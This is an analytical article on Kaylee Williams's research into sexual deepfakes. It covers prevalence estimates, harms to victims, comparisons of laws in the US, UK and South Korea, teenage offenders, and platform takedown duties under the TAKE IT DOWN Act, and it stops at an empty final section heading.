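# Kaylee Williams on Sexual Deepfakes and the Harms of AI-Generated Images

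## Who Kaylee Williams is and what she means by deepfake abuse

Kaylee Williams is a doctoral researcher at the Columbia Journalism School. She studies sexual deepfakes, which are sexually explicit images or videos of real, identifiable people, made or altered with AI without their consent. Since 2023 she has written about them for Tech Policy Press, an online magazine on technology and government, sometimes to argue for particular laws and often to report what other people think. In her academic work she treats them as a form of technology-facilitated gender-based violence, meaning abuse carried out with digital tools and directed at people because of their gender.

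Williams came to the subject through disinformation research. Her Tech Policy Press biography lists a master's degree in political science from Columbia, a research fellowship at Harvard's Shorenstein Center, where she investigated coordinated disinformation and online harassment campaigns, a research associate position at the International Center for Journalists, and freelance reporting on technology policy and social media. By December 2025 she was a PhD candidate at Columbia, according to Tim Bernard's *New Study Examines Features and Policies for 29 AI ‘Undressing’ Apps* (2025). In 2026 she sat on a panel about AI-assisted abuse at the International Journalism Festival with the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa, according to UN Women's *‘The goal is silence’* (2026).

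Some of Williams's work concerns non-sexual fakes. *Synthetic Media Policy* (2025), by Goodman, Williams and Hendrix, covers provenance and authentication, the means of showing where a picture or recording came from. Williams has also written for the Columbia Journalism Review with Sarah Grevy Gotfredsen, a data journalist at Columbia's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. Her guide for reporters in the same magazine, *What Journalists Should Know About Deepfake Detection in 2025* (2025), begins with a case at a high school near Baltimore, where an employee cloned the principal's voice and made him appear to insult students and staff in racist and antisemitic terms. The principal received death threats, and the police needed two forensics experts and FBI consultants to work out where the clip came from. Williams reviewed the research on detection software and told reporters not to rely on these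 tools, mainly because they do badly on any technique missing from their training data.

The principal suffered because people believed the recording. In Williams's account of sexual deepfakes, belief matters much less.

### From celebrity face-swaps to a single photograph

The word "deepfake" originated on Reddit in 2017, as the think tank New America recounts in *A Weapon Against Women in Politics*. Williams tells the early history in her first long piece on the subject, *Exploring Legal Approaches to Regulating Nonconsensual Deepfake Pornography* (2023), drawing on the journalist Samantha Cole's reporting. A small group of anonymous Reddit users wanted to put film stars' faces onto the bodies of adult performers in existing videos. Their software learned one person's face from a large set of photographs, then redrew it over the performer's, frame by frame, matching the angle and expression.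 More and sharper photographs made the result more convincing, which is partly why the first victims were people like Scarlett Johansson and Gal Gadot, whose pictures anybody could download by the hundred.

The same users soon began trading advice on how to make deepfakes from fewer photographs, because they wanted videos of friends, former classmates and coworkers. Reddit banned the group in 2018, and the practice moved to other sites. Williams points out that people were using deepfakes for sexual exploitation well before politicians began to worry about them as propaganda.

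Undressing apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a sexual image, emerged in 2019, according to 34th Street (2026), a student magazine. Current apps often need only one photograph of the victim's face, as Bernard notes. The image generator has already learned what bodies look like from a vast number of other pictures, so it can keep the face and invent the rest. Rochman (2025), in a paper for the Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI), found that the images can cost as little as 31 cents each and take no technical skill to make. In 2017 the likely targets were people who were famous or at least heavily photographed, but now anyone with a profile picture can be targeted.

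### The count behind her opening claim

Williams begins the 2023 report by criticizing the focus on political deepfakes. In May 2019, an altered video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, spread on Facebook. News outlets predicted trouble for the 2020 election, and Representative Adam Schiff warned that the technology could disrupt entire campaigns. The Pelosi video was real footage that somebody had slowed down without using AI, which if anything strengthens Williams's argument. Meanwhile, she writes, the great majority of actual deepfakes were sexual, and almost all of those showed women who had not agreed to appear in them.

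Her figures come from Deeptrace, an Amsterdam firm that estimated in 2019 that there were roughly 15,000 deepfake videos on the open internet, twice as many as the year before. It classed 96 percent of them as pornographic. All of those showed women, and about a quarter showed female K-pop singers.

These numbers are now old, and they were narrow even when they were new. Deeptrace counted only videos on publicly accessible pages. It left out still images and anything people shared in private chats or kept on their own computers, where a fake of a classmate is most likely to stay. A count like this also can't establish consent, and Williams is careful to write that the videos were "likely" made without it. The share of videos also differs from the share of harm, because one forged speech on the eve of a vote could in principle do more damage than a thousand clips that hardly anyone watches.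 But Williams's complaint is about neglect, and the count is good enough to show that lawmakers were discussing a rare use of the technology and passing over the common one.

Later estimates give similar proportions. A 2023 count cited by 34th Street found that 98 percent of deepfakes were pornographic and 99 percent of the people depicted were women, while the campaign group UltraViolet says "at least 90%" are sexual. The American firm Security Hero reported that South Korean singers and actresses made up more than half of the people in sexual deepfakes worldwide, according to an Associated Press story carried by PBS.

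The number of sexual deepfakes is much harder to establish. Williams repeats a journalist's finding that a Google search for "deepfake porn" in October 2022 returned more than 57 million pages, but those results include pages such as news stories and petitions, so the figure is a poor measure of the number of videos. Paris Hilton gives a more useful figure in *Taking down my deepfakes isn't enough* (2026). She and the technology company Loti identified more than 105,000 sexual deepfakes of her, about seven times what Deeptrace found for everybody in 2019. The comparison is rough because Deeptrace counted only videos, and Hilton is Loti's chief advocacy officer, writing as the company launches an app for finding such images. Even after a generous allowance for both, the 2019 total is far out of date.

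FOSI's *The Girls are Online* (2026) cites a far larger projection of around 49 million victims and over 420 million images a year. That projection covers all nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual images, real or AI-generated, made or shared without the consent of the person shown. It doesn't include a separate figure for deepfakes.

### Consent, and why a label does not help

Williams observes that people who post sexual deepfakes usually advertise them as deepfakes and list them beside other AI-generated pornography, for viewers who know the videos are fake. She locates the wrong in the absence of consent rather than in deception. Someone has put a woman into a sexual scene against her will, and labeling the scene as fake doesn't change that. Williams quotes the legal scholars Mary Anne Franks and Ari Ezra Waldman, who wrote in 2019 that manipulated pornography "turns individuals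 into objects of sexual entertainment against their will". Franks had been working on the idea since at least 2011, when she asked, in a passage Rochman quotes, what happens if "one is embodied against one's will".

A serious objection to calling these images abuse is that nobody photographed the woman naked and the body on the screen isn't hers. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X had its chatbot, Grok, digitally undress women in photographs, and some people on X called the results fictional, no more real than a Tom and Jerry cartoon. If consent is all that matters, it is also not obvious why a rude sketch or a written fantasy about a real person should be treated differently.

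The philosopher Alex Fisher replies in *How AI-generated sexual images cause real harm* (2026) that a person looking down from a tall building can know she is safe and still be terrified. Philosophers call such emotions "recalcitrant" because they persist despite what the person believes. Fisher argues that undressed images produce them with unusual force because people identify strongly with how they look online and the fake starts from a genuine photograph. The British MP Jess Asato described a similar experience to the BBC, saying she knew the picture was AI but "viscerally" it was still very realistic. Fisher adds that the victim also learns that a real person felt entitled to do this to her.

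His account also helps with the sketch. He describes a stronger reaction the closer an image comes to looking like the victim's own body, so a photorealistic video and a doodle differ in degree even though she consented to neither. Williams's definition needs a supplement like this to establish where the abuse begins.

Deception can still make the harm worse. Williams quotes Karen Hao, then an editor at MIT Technology Review, on women who received rape and death threats from people who believed the videos were real, and on the prospect of having to explain a fake at every job interview or first date. Labels and detection software can help with this part of the harm, but not the rest. Defamation law is similarly limited. George (2024), in *Defamation in the Time of Deepfakes*, outlines how victims might use it, but it protects people against damaging falsehoods that others could take as fact,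 so it is hard to apply to a video openly presented as fake.

Taking consent seriously also means considering the person whose body is used in a face-swap, whom most discussions leave out. This is usually an adult performer who agreed to the original film but not to the deepfake. AlgorithmWatch's *Click, Strip, Repeat* describes people scraping porn sites for such material without permission, and sex workers who lose control of their livelihood and are rarely recognized as victims. The usual definition of a sexual deepfake requires an identifiable person, so it does not cover a performer whom nobody can recognize, although the reasoning behind it surely does.

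### The evidence on victims

Early in the 2023 report, Williams states that several studies have shown sexual deepfake videos to contribute to depression, post-traumatic stress disorder and suicidal thoughts. She later qualifies this, writing that few researchers had examined sexual deepfakes on their own and that the large body of evidence concerned victims of any kind of image-based sexual abuse, which includes making, sharing or threatening to share sexual images without consent. Those victims were more likely than other people to report the same conditions, as well as anxiety and trouble keeping a job. Most of that research dealt with authentic images.

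The careful version is better because it doesn't assume that findings about authentic pictures apply to synthetic ones, or that a correlation shows a cause. An abusive partner, for instance, might be behind both the leaked photograph and the depression. Fisher's argument gives a reason to expect the findings to apply to synthetic pictures, at least for victims who have seen them. But the cases differ in ways that could matter. When a former boyfriend posts a real photograph, the woman has also been betrayed by someone she trusted. Williams points out that a woman may never find out about a deepfake of her, in which case any damage comes through what other people see and do.

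Later writers have mostly continued to draw on the same research. Fisher quotes a finding that having nude or sexual images shared without consent often has psychological consequences comparable to those of sexual violence. Hilton quotes a figure for NCII in general, that 51 percent of victims have contemplated suicide.

Williams has since helped gather evidence on online violence, a broader subject than sexual deepfakes. For a report that UN Women commissioned, Posetti, Hellmueller and Williams analyzed a survey of 641 women in 119 countries, including journalists, activists and human rights defenders. Seventy percent had experienced online violence in the course of their work, and 24 percent of those, or about one in six of all the women surveyed, identified abuse generated or amplified with AI. Writers and other public communicators reported AI-assisted abuse at the highest rate, 30.3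 percent, and journalists and media workers at the lowest, 19.4 percent. Four in ten of the women surveyed linked online violence to offline attacks or harassment, including stalking and physical assault. Among women journalists, 42 percent did, against 20 percent in a comparable survey in 2020.

The researchers reached these women through the networks of UN Women, UNESCO and similar bodies, so the percentages can't be generalized to all women in public life. The link to offline attacks is the respondents' own judgment. "AI-assisted" also covers disinformation and other harassment, so the figures don't show how common sexual deepfakes are or how they alone affect victims' health.

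They do bear on careers. In a release from City St George's, the London university where Posetti teaches, one of the report's co-authors says that police tell women to leave social media, take less visible roles or step away from their jobs. A woman who follows that advice has lost work because of the abuse, even if no employer believed a fake. Sexual abuse can also be a way to silence reporters and activists politically, which blurs the distinction Williams started with in 2023 between the political danger that got the attention and the neglected sexual one.

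### "Deepfake porn", "revenge porn" and the alternatives

UltraViolet asks journalists to stop writing "deepfake porn" because it says the phrase minimizes a form of image-based sexual abuse. "Pornography" suggests a product with willing performers and describes the images from the viewer's side. "Revenge porn", the common name for sexual images shared to punish a former partner, has the same problem. It also builds the offender's motive into the name and suggests that the victim did something to provoke him.

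Terminology varies between writers and within Williams's own work. Noel (2024), in *Journalist Emanuel Maiberg Addresses AI and the Rise of Deepfake Pornography*, treats NCII and "deepfake pornography" as synonyms, though NCII also covers authentic photographs. In 2023 Williams wrote of "nonconsensual pornographic deepfakes", which she already classed as image-based sexual abuse. *There Are No Limits!* (2025), her study of 29 undressing apps, instead uses "nonconsensual intimate deepfakes".

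Williams kept deepfakes apart from revenge porn because, she argued in 2023, people make sexual deepfakes mostly for sexual gratification, often without the victim's knowledge, whereas revenge porn is meant to hurt. She called her evidence for this anecdotal, and the argument has held up less well than her definition. *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026), an Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) analysis of requests for such content and the online discussions around them, reports gratification and voyeurism among the motives but considers control and power more fundamental. It also found that public humiliation was a common aim. Kevin Butler, who studies the forums where people share these tools, told the University of Florida for *Tracing the online networks behind AI-generated nude images* (2026) that NCII and domestic violence are strongly linked.

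So the two kinds of offender overlap more than Williams allowed. Her definition still holds, because it doesn't depend on motive. A man who makes a video of a colleague for his own pleasure and a man who makes one to drive her out of her job have both acted without the woman's consent. Under a law that punishes only the intent to harass, the first man may go unpunished.

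## What the law should forbid, and whom it should punish

Under Virginia's House Bill 2678, in force since 2019, a person who shares a fabricated sexual image can be jailed for up to 12 months, but only if they meant to "coerce, harass, or intimidate" the person depicted. Williams made this kind of condition, called an intent requirement, one of the main objects of her criticism in her May 2023 report. She compared Virginia's law with California's Assembly Bill 602, the Online Safety Bill then before the British Parliament, and South Korea's 2020 amendment to its law on sexual crimes.

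### Four laws and three requirements

Williams compared only countries that protect free speech, so she left out China, although she considered its law one of the strictest. She starts from the premise that a general ban on nonconsensual pornography, like Canada's or Australia's, doesn't go far enough in such countries. According to Danielle Citron, a law professor at the University of Virginia, deepfakes have historically counted as "artistic expression", and others have likened them to fan fiction. Williams therefore wants laws that specifically target sexual deepfakes as a form of sexual abuse.

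Williams based her requirements for sexual deepfake laws on the faults of existing ones. California only let victims sue a person who shared an image, which she considered a merely financial deterrent. Virginia's law required malicious intent. The British bill made sharing without consent a crime whatever the motive, but like the two American laws, it let people make sexual deepfakes for themselves. Only South Korea's law, as she read it, banned both making and sharing them, applied regardless of malice, and allowed prison sentences. She called it the "gold standard" and thought a law that lacked any of these three features would be "essentially useless" to victims.

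One of Williams's complaints about California's law, that defendants would simply plead ignorance, seems mistaken. The victim there has to show that the person who shared the image knew, or reasonably should have known, that she hadn't consented. The words "should have known" are meant to defeat that plea, because they cover a defendant who failed to realize what a reasonable person would have. The UK Parliament later put a similar test into the *Online Safety Act 2023*, under which an offender is someone who "does not reasonably believe" that the person shown consents. Some test of this kind is hard to avoid, since without one a court could convict a man who had good reason to think he was sharing a consensual performance.

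### The coworker and the admirer

Williams tests the laws on two imaginary men. One is a coworker or neighbor who makes several sexual deepfakes of a woman for his own entertainment and shows them to no one. The other shares his deepfakes and tells the court that he did it out of "admiration".

South Korea's law dealt with the second man as Williams described, but she misread how it applied to the first. The 2020 version punished a person who made a sexual deepfake "for the purpose of distribution", as The Asia Business Daily reported in May 2024. Williams was right that prosecutors didn't have to prove malice, since a person can plan to share an image without wishing to hurt anyone. But they did have to prove that the maker planned to share it, and the coworker in her hypothetical has no such plan. Neither South Korea's law nor California's would have applied to him in 2023. When Williams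 wrote, none of the four laws met all three of her requirements.

She also overstated two penalties. She gave the Korean maximum for distributing deepfakes for profit as 12 years, but The Asia Business Daily's *'Deepfake and Realdoll'... Double Standards Amid Similar Concerns* gives it as seven. She wrote that people convicted under the British law would face a minimum of two years. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the basic offence that Parliament enacted carries a maximum of six months, and the graver versions carry a maximum of two years.

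Both countries have since closed the gap she cared about most:

| Law | The coworker who keeps his images | The man who shares and pleads admiration |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 602 (2019) | No liability | Damages |
| Virginia HB 2678 (2019) | No offence | No offence, if the court believes him |
| South Korea, 2020 version | No offence | Up to five years |
| South Korea since October 2024 | Up to seven years | Up to seven years |
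| UK Online Safety Act (2023) | No offence | Up to six months, or two years if he did it for sexual gratification |
| England and Wales since February 2026 | Up to six months | Unchanged |

The admirer's defence succeeds in Virginia, but an English prosecutor could use it against him, because Parliament made sharing for sexual gratification one of the two more serious offences. The other is sharing to cause alarm, distress or humiliation.

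England's ban on creating sexual deepfakes is in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A person commits the offence by intentionally creating an image that appears to be a photograph or film of another adult in an intimate state, without that adult's consent and without reasonably believing that they consent. Motive is irrelevant, but the accused has a defence if they prove a "reasonable excuse". The government must review that defence within two years. Asking somebody else to make the image is a separate offence, even if nobody makes it or the person asked is abroad. A pencil sketch remains legal because the image must look like a photograph or film, but captioning a photorealistic picture as fake does not make it legal.

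South Korea went much further after journalists and police in 2024 uncovered Telegram networks making sexual deepfakes of women and girls. Cha, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *My Body is Not Your Porn*, count victims in more than 500 schools. They describe demonstrators in Seoul demanding punishment for "creators, distributors, and viewers alike", and the National Assembly largely agreed. Prosecutors no longer have to prove an intent to distribute. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Government Strengthens Sentences for Deepfake Sexual Exploitation Materials*, making or sharing a sexual deepfake now carries up to seven years in prison, or at least three if done for profit, and buying, keeping or watching one carries up to three.

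In April 2026 the Supreme Court of Korea (2026) ruled on a case that partly resembled the coworker's. In 2019 a man had combined the face of a woman in his university department with a picture of somebody else's bare breasts, and by the end of 2020 he had 195 such fakes on his phone. Investigators seized the phone in December 2024, two months after possession became a crime. A lower court acquitted him on this count because he had done nothing new with the files since the law changed. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that possession continues for as long as a person keeps control of a file, so the state could punish him for those two months. He also faced charges of selling and distributing other abuse material, which suggests that some people who keep private collections of fakes also distribute abuse material.

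### The free-speech objection to banning private images

Williams guesses that California's legislators left creation out to avoid a challenge under the First Amendment, the US Constitution's guarantee of free speech, or to interfere as little as possible with private behavior. Both concerns are reasonable. A man who keeps a picture on his hard drive has communicated nothing, and the police can hardly find it without searching his devices. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the US Supreme Court held that a state may not punish someone merely for having obscene material at home.

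A ban on private images can also expand to cover images of fictional people. A court acquitted a man in the Korean city of Goyang who had shared AI-generated pictures of naked women on Telegram, because the evidence didn't show that any of the women was real. Jung (2026), in *Korea moves to criminalize AI-generated sexual content of fictional people*, reports that ten lawmakers have responded with a bill that would punish making such pictures with up to seven years in prison, and viewing them with up to three, even when they depict no real person. Williams's reasoning doesn't support this bill, because a fictional woman can't give or refuse consent.

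Williams answers the free-speech objection with Mary Anne Franks's argument that leaving deepfakes alone is itself "a normative choice". On this view, governments that rely on counterspeech, the idea that people can answer bad speech with more speech, are already choosing whose speech to protect, because they let the abuse drive women out of public discussion.

This reply is strong where men share the images, but weaker for the coworker, because his images can't silence a woman who never learns of them. Perhaps such images silence women indirectly, if women withdraw because they know that anyone can make them with impunity. A 17-year-old quoted in ABC News' *In South Korea, deepfake porn wrecks women's lives and deepens gender conflict* had taken all her photographs off Instagram, but she was reacting to a scandal about images that people had shared.

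Risk is a better ground for the ban. Once a convincing fake exists, sending it takes a second, and the victim can't get it back. Two Korean civil courts have awarded damages on this basis without evidence of any sharing, according to the law blog post *The fear of being exposed is harm enough* (2026). In one case, a man had used a Telegram bot to make eight videos with the victim's face and saved them on an external drive. He did intend to distribute them, so his case differs from the coworker's. When Alex Davies-Jones, the British minister for victims, brought the English offence into force, she similarly cited the harm done by the fear that somebody will share an image (*Commencement of Offences Relating to the Creation of Deepfake Intimate Images*, 2026). If risk is the justification, though, making an image should carry a lighter maximum penalty than sharing one, and in South Korea it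 doesn't.

### One victim, several states

American states disagree even about what a deepfake is. In *US States Struggle to Define “Deepfakes” and Related Terms* (2024), Williams compared the wording of their laws. At the time, the advocacy group Public Citizen counted 21 states with a deepfake law covering adults. Texas defined a deepfake as a video made "with the intent to deceive", which excludes still images and arguably anything its maker labels as fake. Minnesota's definition also included photographs and sound recordings.

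Minnesota and California both required the image to be realistic enough to fool a reasonable person. Williams accepts that this keeps obvious parodies out of court, but she worries about women whose abusers make crude images or admit that the images are fake. A court could well decide that a caption admitting the fakery doesn't make a photorealistic picture less realistic. Crude images are harder to address because legislators can't cover them all without also covering sketches.

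Williams considers intent the most significant difference between the states' laws, apart from their definitions. Washington and Iowa made publishing a sexual deepfake a crime in every instance. Hawaii required an intent to "harm substantially" the person's health, career, reputation or relationships, or an act of revenge. Georgia's law applied only where the posting was harassment or caused financial loss. Williams groups Georgia with Hawaii, but financial loss is a consequence, not an intention, so a woman who lost her job might have a case in Georgia whatever the man had intended. Legislators write these clauses to protect free expression, but Williams argues that an intent requirement gives a defence to the many makers of deepfakes, particularly of Korean celebrities, who say they admire the women they depict.

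She then imagines a young woman whose Instagram profile picture somebody has turned into an explicit image. In 2024 she would probably have had a remedy in California but not in Texas, where the legal definition covered only video. If the image was unrealistic, Indiana might have treated it as a crime, while Idaho and New Hampshire might not. If the man who made it convinced a court that he had acted out of affection, she could have sought justice in Florida but not in Virginia.

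Parts of the example are now out of date. According to a table of statutes in WashU Law's *Explicit Images*, Texas has had a further law since September 2025 on the "unlawful production or distribution" of sexually explicit material, and Idaho's revised law took effect in July 2026. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act has also made it a crime to publish such images, though not to make them. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) report in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* that Public Citizen was tracking 45 state laws on the subject by early 2026. The earlier figure counted states rather than laws, but such laws have clearly spread.

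Several states now forbid creating sexual deepfakes, as Williams wanted. Ding and colleagues point out that these laws don't clearly define who counts as a "creator", a difficulty Williams didn't foresee in 2023. The man who uploads the photograph is an obvious candidate, but the company whose model generates the body might also count.

### When the offender is a child

Both of Williams's imaginary men are adults. In *Minors Are On the Frontlines of the Sexual Deepfake Epidemic* (2024), she wrote about schools. In November 2023, the Wall Street Journal had reported that students at a New Jersey high school used an undressing app to make sexual images of more than 30 girls and shared them in group chats. Francesca Mani, a student there, later campaigned for a federal law.

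Williams cites a survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a think tank, in which 15 percent of public high school students knew of at least one sexual deepfake of somebody connected with their school in the previous school year. CDT extrapolates this to 2.3 million of the country's 15.3 million public high school students. The estimate counts students who had heard of an image rather than victims, and a single image discussed throughout a school could account for a thousand of them. A 2024 survey by Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, comes closer to counting victims. It found that one in eight people aged 13 to 20 personally knew a victim, according to Louk (2026) in *Deepfakes, Real Enforcement Challenges*, though several of them may know the same victim.

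Florida arrested two boys, aged 13 and 14, for making intimate images of their classmates and charged them with third-degree felonies, the same grade as car theft. Anna Gjika, a sociologist at the State University of New York who studies sexual violence among young people, told Williams that the boys would probably have faced a lighter punishment for sharing authentic nudes. That disparity is hard to defend. Gjika questioned "whether criminalizing youth is the best way to go". In her view, the boys used new technology for an old behavior, since boys have long collected and shared sexual pictures of girls to gain standing with other boys. CDT's researchers feared that current policies would push children from school into prison, and they wanted schools to train teachers and teach the subject in class.

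Williams acknowledges the difficulty of imposing heavy penalties on minors but still calls for imprisonment. These positions are compatible, because she asks the law to allow prison sentences, not to require them for every offender. Her rule that the offence should not require malice is more of a problem, because a 13-year-old who thinks he is playing a joke would commit the same offence as a man waging a campaign of harassment, and someone would have to distinguish between them later.

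Some states already treat first-time or young offenders more leniently. *As Deepfake Bans Take Effect, Child Offenders Remain a Stumbling Block* (Mithani, 2025) describes a Florida law of May 2025 that makes a first offence of harassment with intimate images a misdemeanor and a second a felony. A new South Carolina law sends minors with no related record to family court and recommends counseling. These laws suggest a sensible amendment to Williams's position, in which malice stays out of the definition of the crime but courts consider it, along with age, when choosing a penalty. This would answer most of Gjika's doubts without restoring the defence that the offender acted out of admiration.

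The harshest laws are often those on child sexual abuse material (CSAM), or sexual imagery of minors. Many states have extended these laws to AI-generated images. Williams counted at least 15 such states in October 2024, and WashU Law's table now lists about 20. Texas's law covers images that depict no actual child, which may conflict with a 2002 Supreme Court ruling, *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*. The school cases mostly avoid that problem because a fake of a classmate depicts a real child, but they subject boys to statutes that legislators wrote with adult predators in mind. The first person charged under Louisiana's law was a 32-year-old man. Mithani reports that the state's five-year minimum sentence applies at any age.

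Penalties this severe may lead to no punishment at all. Lindsay Hawthorne of Enough Abuse, a nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, told Mithani that most prosecutors would drop a case if the only alternative was adult penalties. There is little evidence of how American courts treat these children.

South Korea has better figures. As of October 2024, 411 of the roughly 500 people police had caught for deepfake offences were teenagers, and 78 suspects were too young for criminal liability, according to The Korea Times (2024). The Star's *Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes* (2025) reports that police recorded 1,553 cases over the following year, and that nearly 62 percent of suspects were teenagers. Cha and colleagues describe a middle school student who made 177 deepfakes and sold them on Telegram, so not all such offenders are naive. But Cho Seung-no, who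 leads a cybercrime team in the Seoul police, says in The Korea Times' *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* (2026) that many young suspects didn't realize they were committing a serious offence.

A penalty can't deter somebody who doesn't know about it. The main evidence that penalties do deter is a 2017 survey, which Mithani cites, where people who had committed image-based sexual abuse named jail as one of the strongest deterrents. But the survey came two years before the first undressing apps, and what people say would have stopped them is a weak guide to what would stop a 14-year-old.

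Prison was also fairly unlikely under the law that Williams admired. Courts imprisoned fewer than a third of the 87 people Korean prosecutors indicted for deepfake crimes between 2021 and 2024, ABC News reports. Many cases never reached indictment. Kim found in *Shades of Deepfake, Digital Sex Crimes and Minor Protection* that in 2023 police suspended 38 percent of their deepfake investigations, compared with 11 percent for digital sex crimes generally, nearly always because they had no suspect. Police have since pursued these crimes much harder, but they still depend on foreign companies to identify people. In the 2025 crackdown on online sex crimes, Korean police sent 26,697 requests for data to foreign messaging services and platforms and got answers to 58 percent.

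## What platforms and AI companies owe the people depicted

The companies that hold a suspect's account data also control how long the images stay online. Victims most urgently want the images removed quickly, according to *Mapping the Burden*, Harlan, Jo and Crockett's study of how seven platforms handle reports of NCII. Since March 2024, Williams has written about what companies should do. At first she mostly reported other people's proposals, and took a clear position of her own only once Congress was close to forcing platforms to act.

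### Proposals from the first deepfake summit

*AI Experts, Officials, and Survivors Talk Policy Solutions* (Williams, 2024) covers the first global summit on deepfake abuse, a two-day online conference that the campaign group My Image My Choice organized with the dating app Bumble and others. A count the group commissioned found more than 270,000 sexual deepfakes on the open internet, with over 4 billion total views. Search engines drove most of that traffic. Berkeley professor Hany Farid and disinformation researcher Nina Jankowicz therefore wanted Google and other companies to keep sites dedicated to such material out of search results. Farid thought Google only had to enforce its own terms of service.

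He also wanted Congress to change Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects platforms from liability for what their users publish. Because of it, a victim can sue the person who posted a deepfake but generally not the site that showed it. Farid argued that removing the immunity would "change the financial incentives". Ann Olivarius, an anti-discrimination lawyer, proposed restricting the First Amendment. Nearly all the speakers agreed that watermarking, which marks an image as AI-generated, would do little for victims.

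Williams reports these ideas without endorsing any of them. Cleaning up search results needs no new law, but it leaves the decision to Google. Ending the immunity would put pressure on every platform, but if victims could sue over any post, companies would have a reason to delete anything that looked risky, including lawful material. Congress later faced the same problem with a much narrower law.

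### Three announcements in July 2024

Four months after the summit, three large companies seemed to be acting against sexual deepfakes. *Big Tech May (Finally) Be Taking Explicit Deepfakes Seriously* (Williams, 2024) began with Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what to remove. The Board considered AI-generated sexual images of two public figures, one Indian and one American, and overruled Meta's decision to leave the Indian woman's image on Instagram. It rejected labeling as a remedy "because the harms stem from the sharing and viewing of these images", a position close to what Williams argued in 2023.

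Meta had to remove the images, but it could ignore the Board's wider recommendations, such as replacing the phrase "derogatory sexualized photoshop" in its rules with wording users would understand. Months later, CBS News found that deepfakes were still common on Facebook, according to *Why Congress Is On Sound Legal Footing* (Bond, 2025).

Microsoft published a report asking governments to act, and its president, Brad Smith, called criminal penalties for creating and distributing AI-generated NCII "common sense and sorely needed". Earlier that year, someone had used Microsoft's own image generator to make the deepfakes of Taylor Swift that spread across X. The law Smith wanted was easy for Microsoft to ask for because it would have punished that user without requiring the company to improve its safeguards. Congress has since criminalized distributing AI-generated NCII, but not creating it.

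Google promised the most concrete changes. It made removal requests easier and lowered the ranking of sites that host sexual deepfakes. When somebody searched for deepfakes of a named person, it would try to show news articles instead. When Williams checked, the changes seemed to work for stars like Swift and Scarlett Johansson, but she still found deepfakes of less famous influencers in the first three pages of results.

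She did this within a week of the announcement and doesn't say how many names she tried, so it is only a spot check. The pattern makes sense, though, because Google can fill a page with news about Johansson but has nothing to put in place of a deepfake of a woman no journalist has written about. Later evidence is mixed. The technology publication Indicator found in *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* that Google's removal form in May 2026 had an option for content that falsely shows a person in a sexual act. But Harlan and colleagues cite a 2025 ISD study in which Google, Yahoo and Bing all returned links to undressing tools among their first 20 results. Google's promise concerned deepfakes of named people, so Google could have kept it and still led users to the tools.

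Williams thought it "wholly unclear" whether any of the three announcements would reduce abuse or were "mere corporate gesturing". *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026) describes an experiment on X that supports Williams's doubt. Qiwei Li and colleagues at the University of Michigan posted 50 AI-generated nude images of people who don't exist, then reported half under X's own policy on nonconsensual nudity and half as copyright infringement. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours, and none of the others in three weeks. The experiment covers one platform and few images, but the difference is about as large as it could be. X risked a lawsuit if it ignored a valid copyright notice, but not if it ignored its own policy.

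### What the TAKE IT DOWN Act requires

The TAKE IT DOWN Act now also puts legal pressure on platforms to act on reports of NCII. The Senate passed it unanimously in February 2025, and the House passed it 409 to 2 on Monday, April 28 (Williams says Tuesday). It became law on May 19.

The criminal part of U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it an offence to knowingly publish a "digital forgery" of an identifiable person online. A digital forgery is an intimate image, made or altered with software, that a reasonable person couldn't tell from an authentic one. If the person depicted is an adult, prosecutors have to show that:

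- she didn't consent to the publication;
- she hadn't voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting;
- the image isn't a matter of public concern;
- the publisher meant to cause harm, or the publication did cause harm, whether psychological, financial or reputational.

Publishing a deepfake carries a maximum sentence of two years, or three if it shows a minor. For images of minors, prosecutors must prove an intent either to "abuse, humiliate, harass, or degrade" the child or to arouse or gratify someone's sexual desire. Threatening to publish a deepfake carries up to 18 months, or 30 months if it shows a minor. The Act has similar offences for authentic images.

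The TAKE IT DOWN Act's test of intent to "abuse, humiliate, harass, or degrade" the subject applies only to minors, and even for them it is one of two alternatives. *Free Speech Advocates Express Concerns As TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes* (Williams, 2025) wrongly says that the offence requires this intent whatever the subject's age, which makes the Act look like the state laws whose intent requirements Williams had criticized. Under the Act, the admirer in her 2023 hypothetical could go to prison if the woman suffered harm, while the coworker commits no offence.

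Prosecutors must prove a purpose when the victim is a child but not when she is an adult, which seems backwards. The difference may matter less than it appears to, because sexual gratification is a common purpose and the Act leaves existing CSAM laws in force.

The other part of the Act requires platforms to remove material within a set time after somebody reports it, a duty known as notice and takedown. Platforms had until May 19, 2026 to set up a process for this. The person depicted or "an authorized person acting on behalf of such individual" can file a request. It must include a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image and a statement that the person believes in good faith that the image is nonconsensual. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) points out that the Act doesn't define who counts as authorized, so anyone can claim to be.

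The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and to make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove "known identical copies". Companies such as Meta do this by hashing, in which software turns an image into a short code and looks for the same code elsewhere on the platform. The duty doesn't extend to other platforms or, read literally, to altered copies. A woman whose image has spread to five sites has to find it on each one and send each site a request.

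The duty applies to sites and apps that mainly carry material from users, and to any that publish NCII as a regular part of their business. It doesn't apply to email or to most sites whose operators choose the content themselves. Harlan and colleagues report that the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs a national helpline for victims, objects to exempting those sites. But a site that regularly publishes NCII loses the exemption, which weakens the objection.

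The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the duty and can seek up to $53,088 per violation. The Act gives victims no right to sue a platform. It also leaves Section 230 unchanged, and The Regulatory Review's *The Promise and Limits of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* describes the Act as a set of compliance rules alongside Section 230's immunity. Platforms therefore have some of the financial incentive Farid wanted, but only as far as the FTC chooses to enforce the duty.

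### The dispute over removal on request

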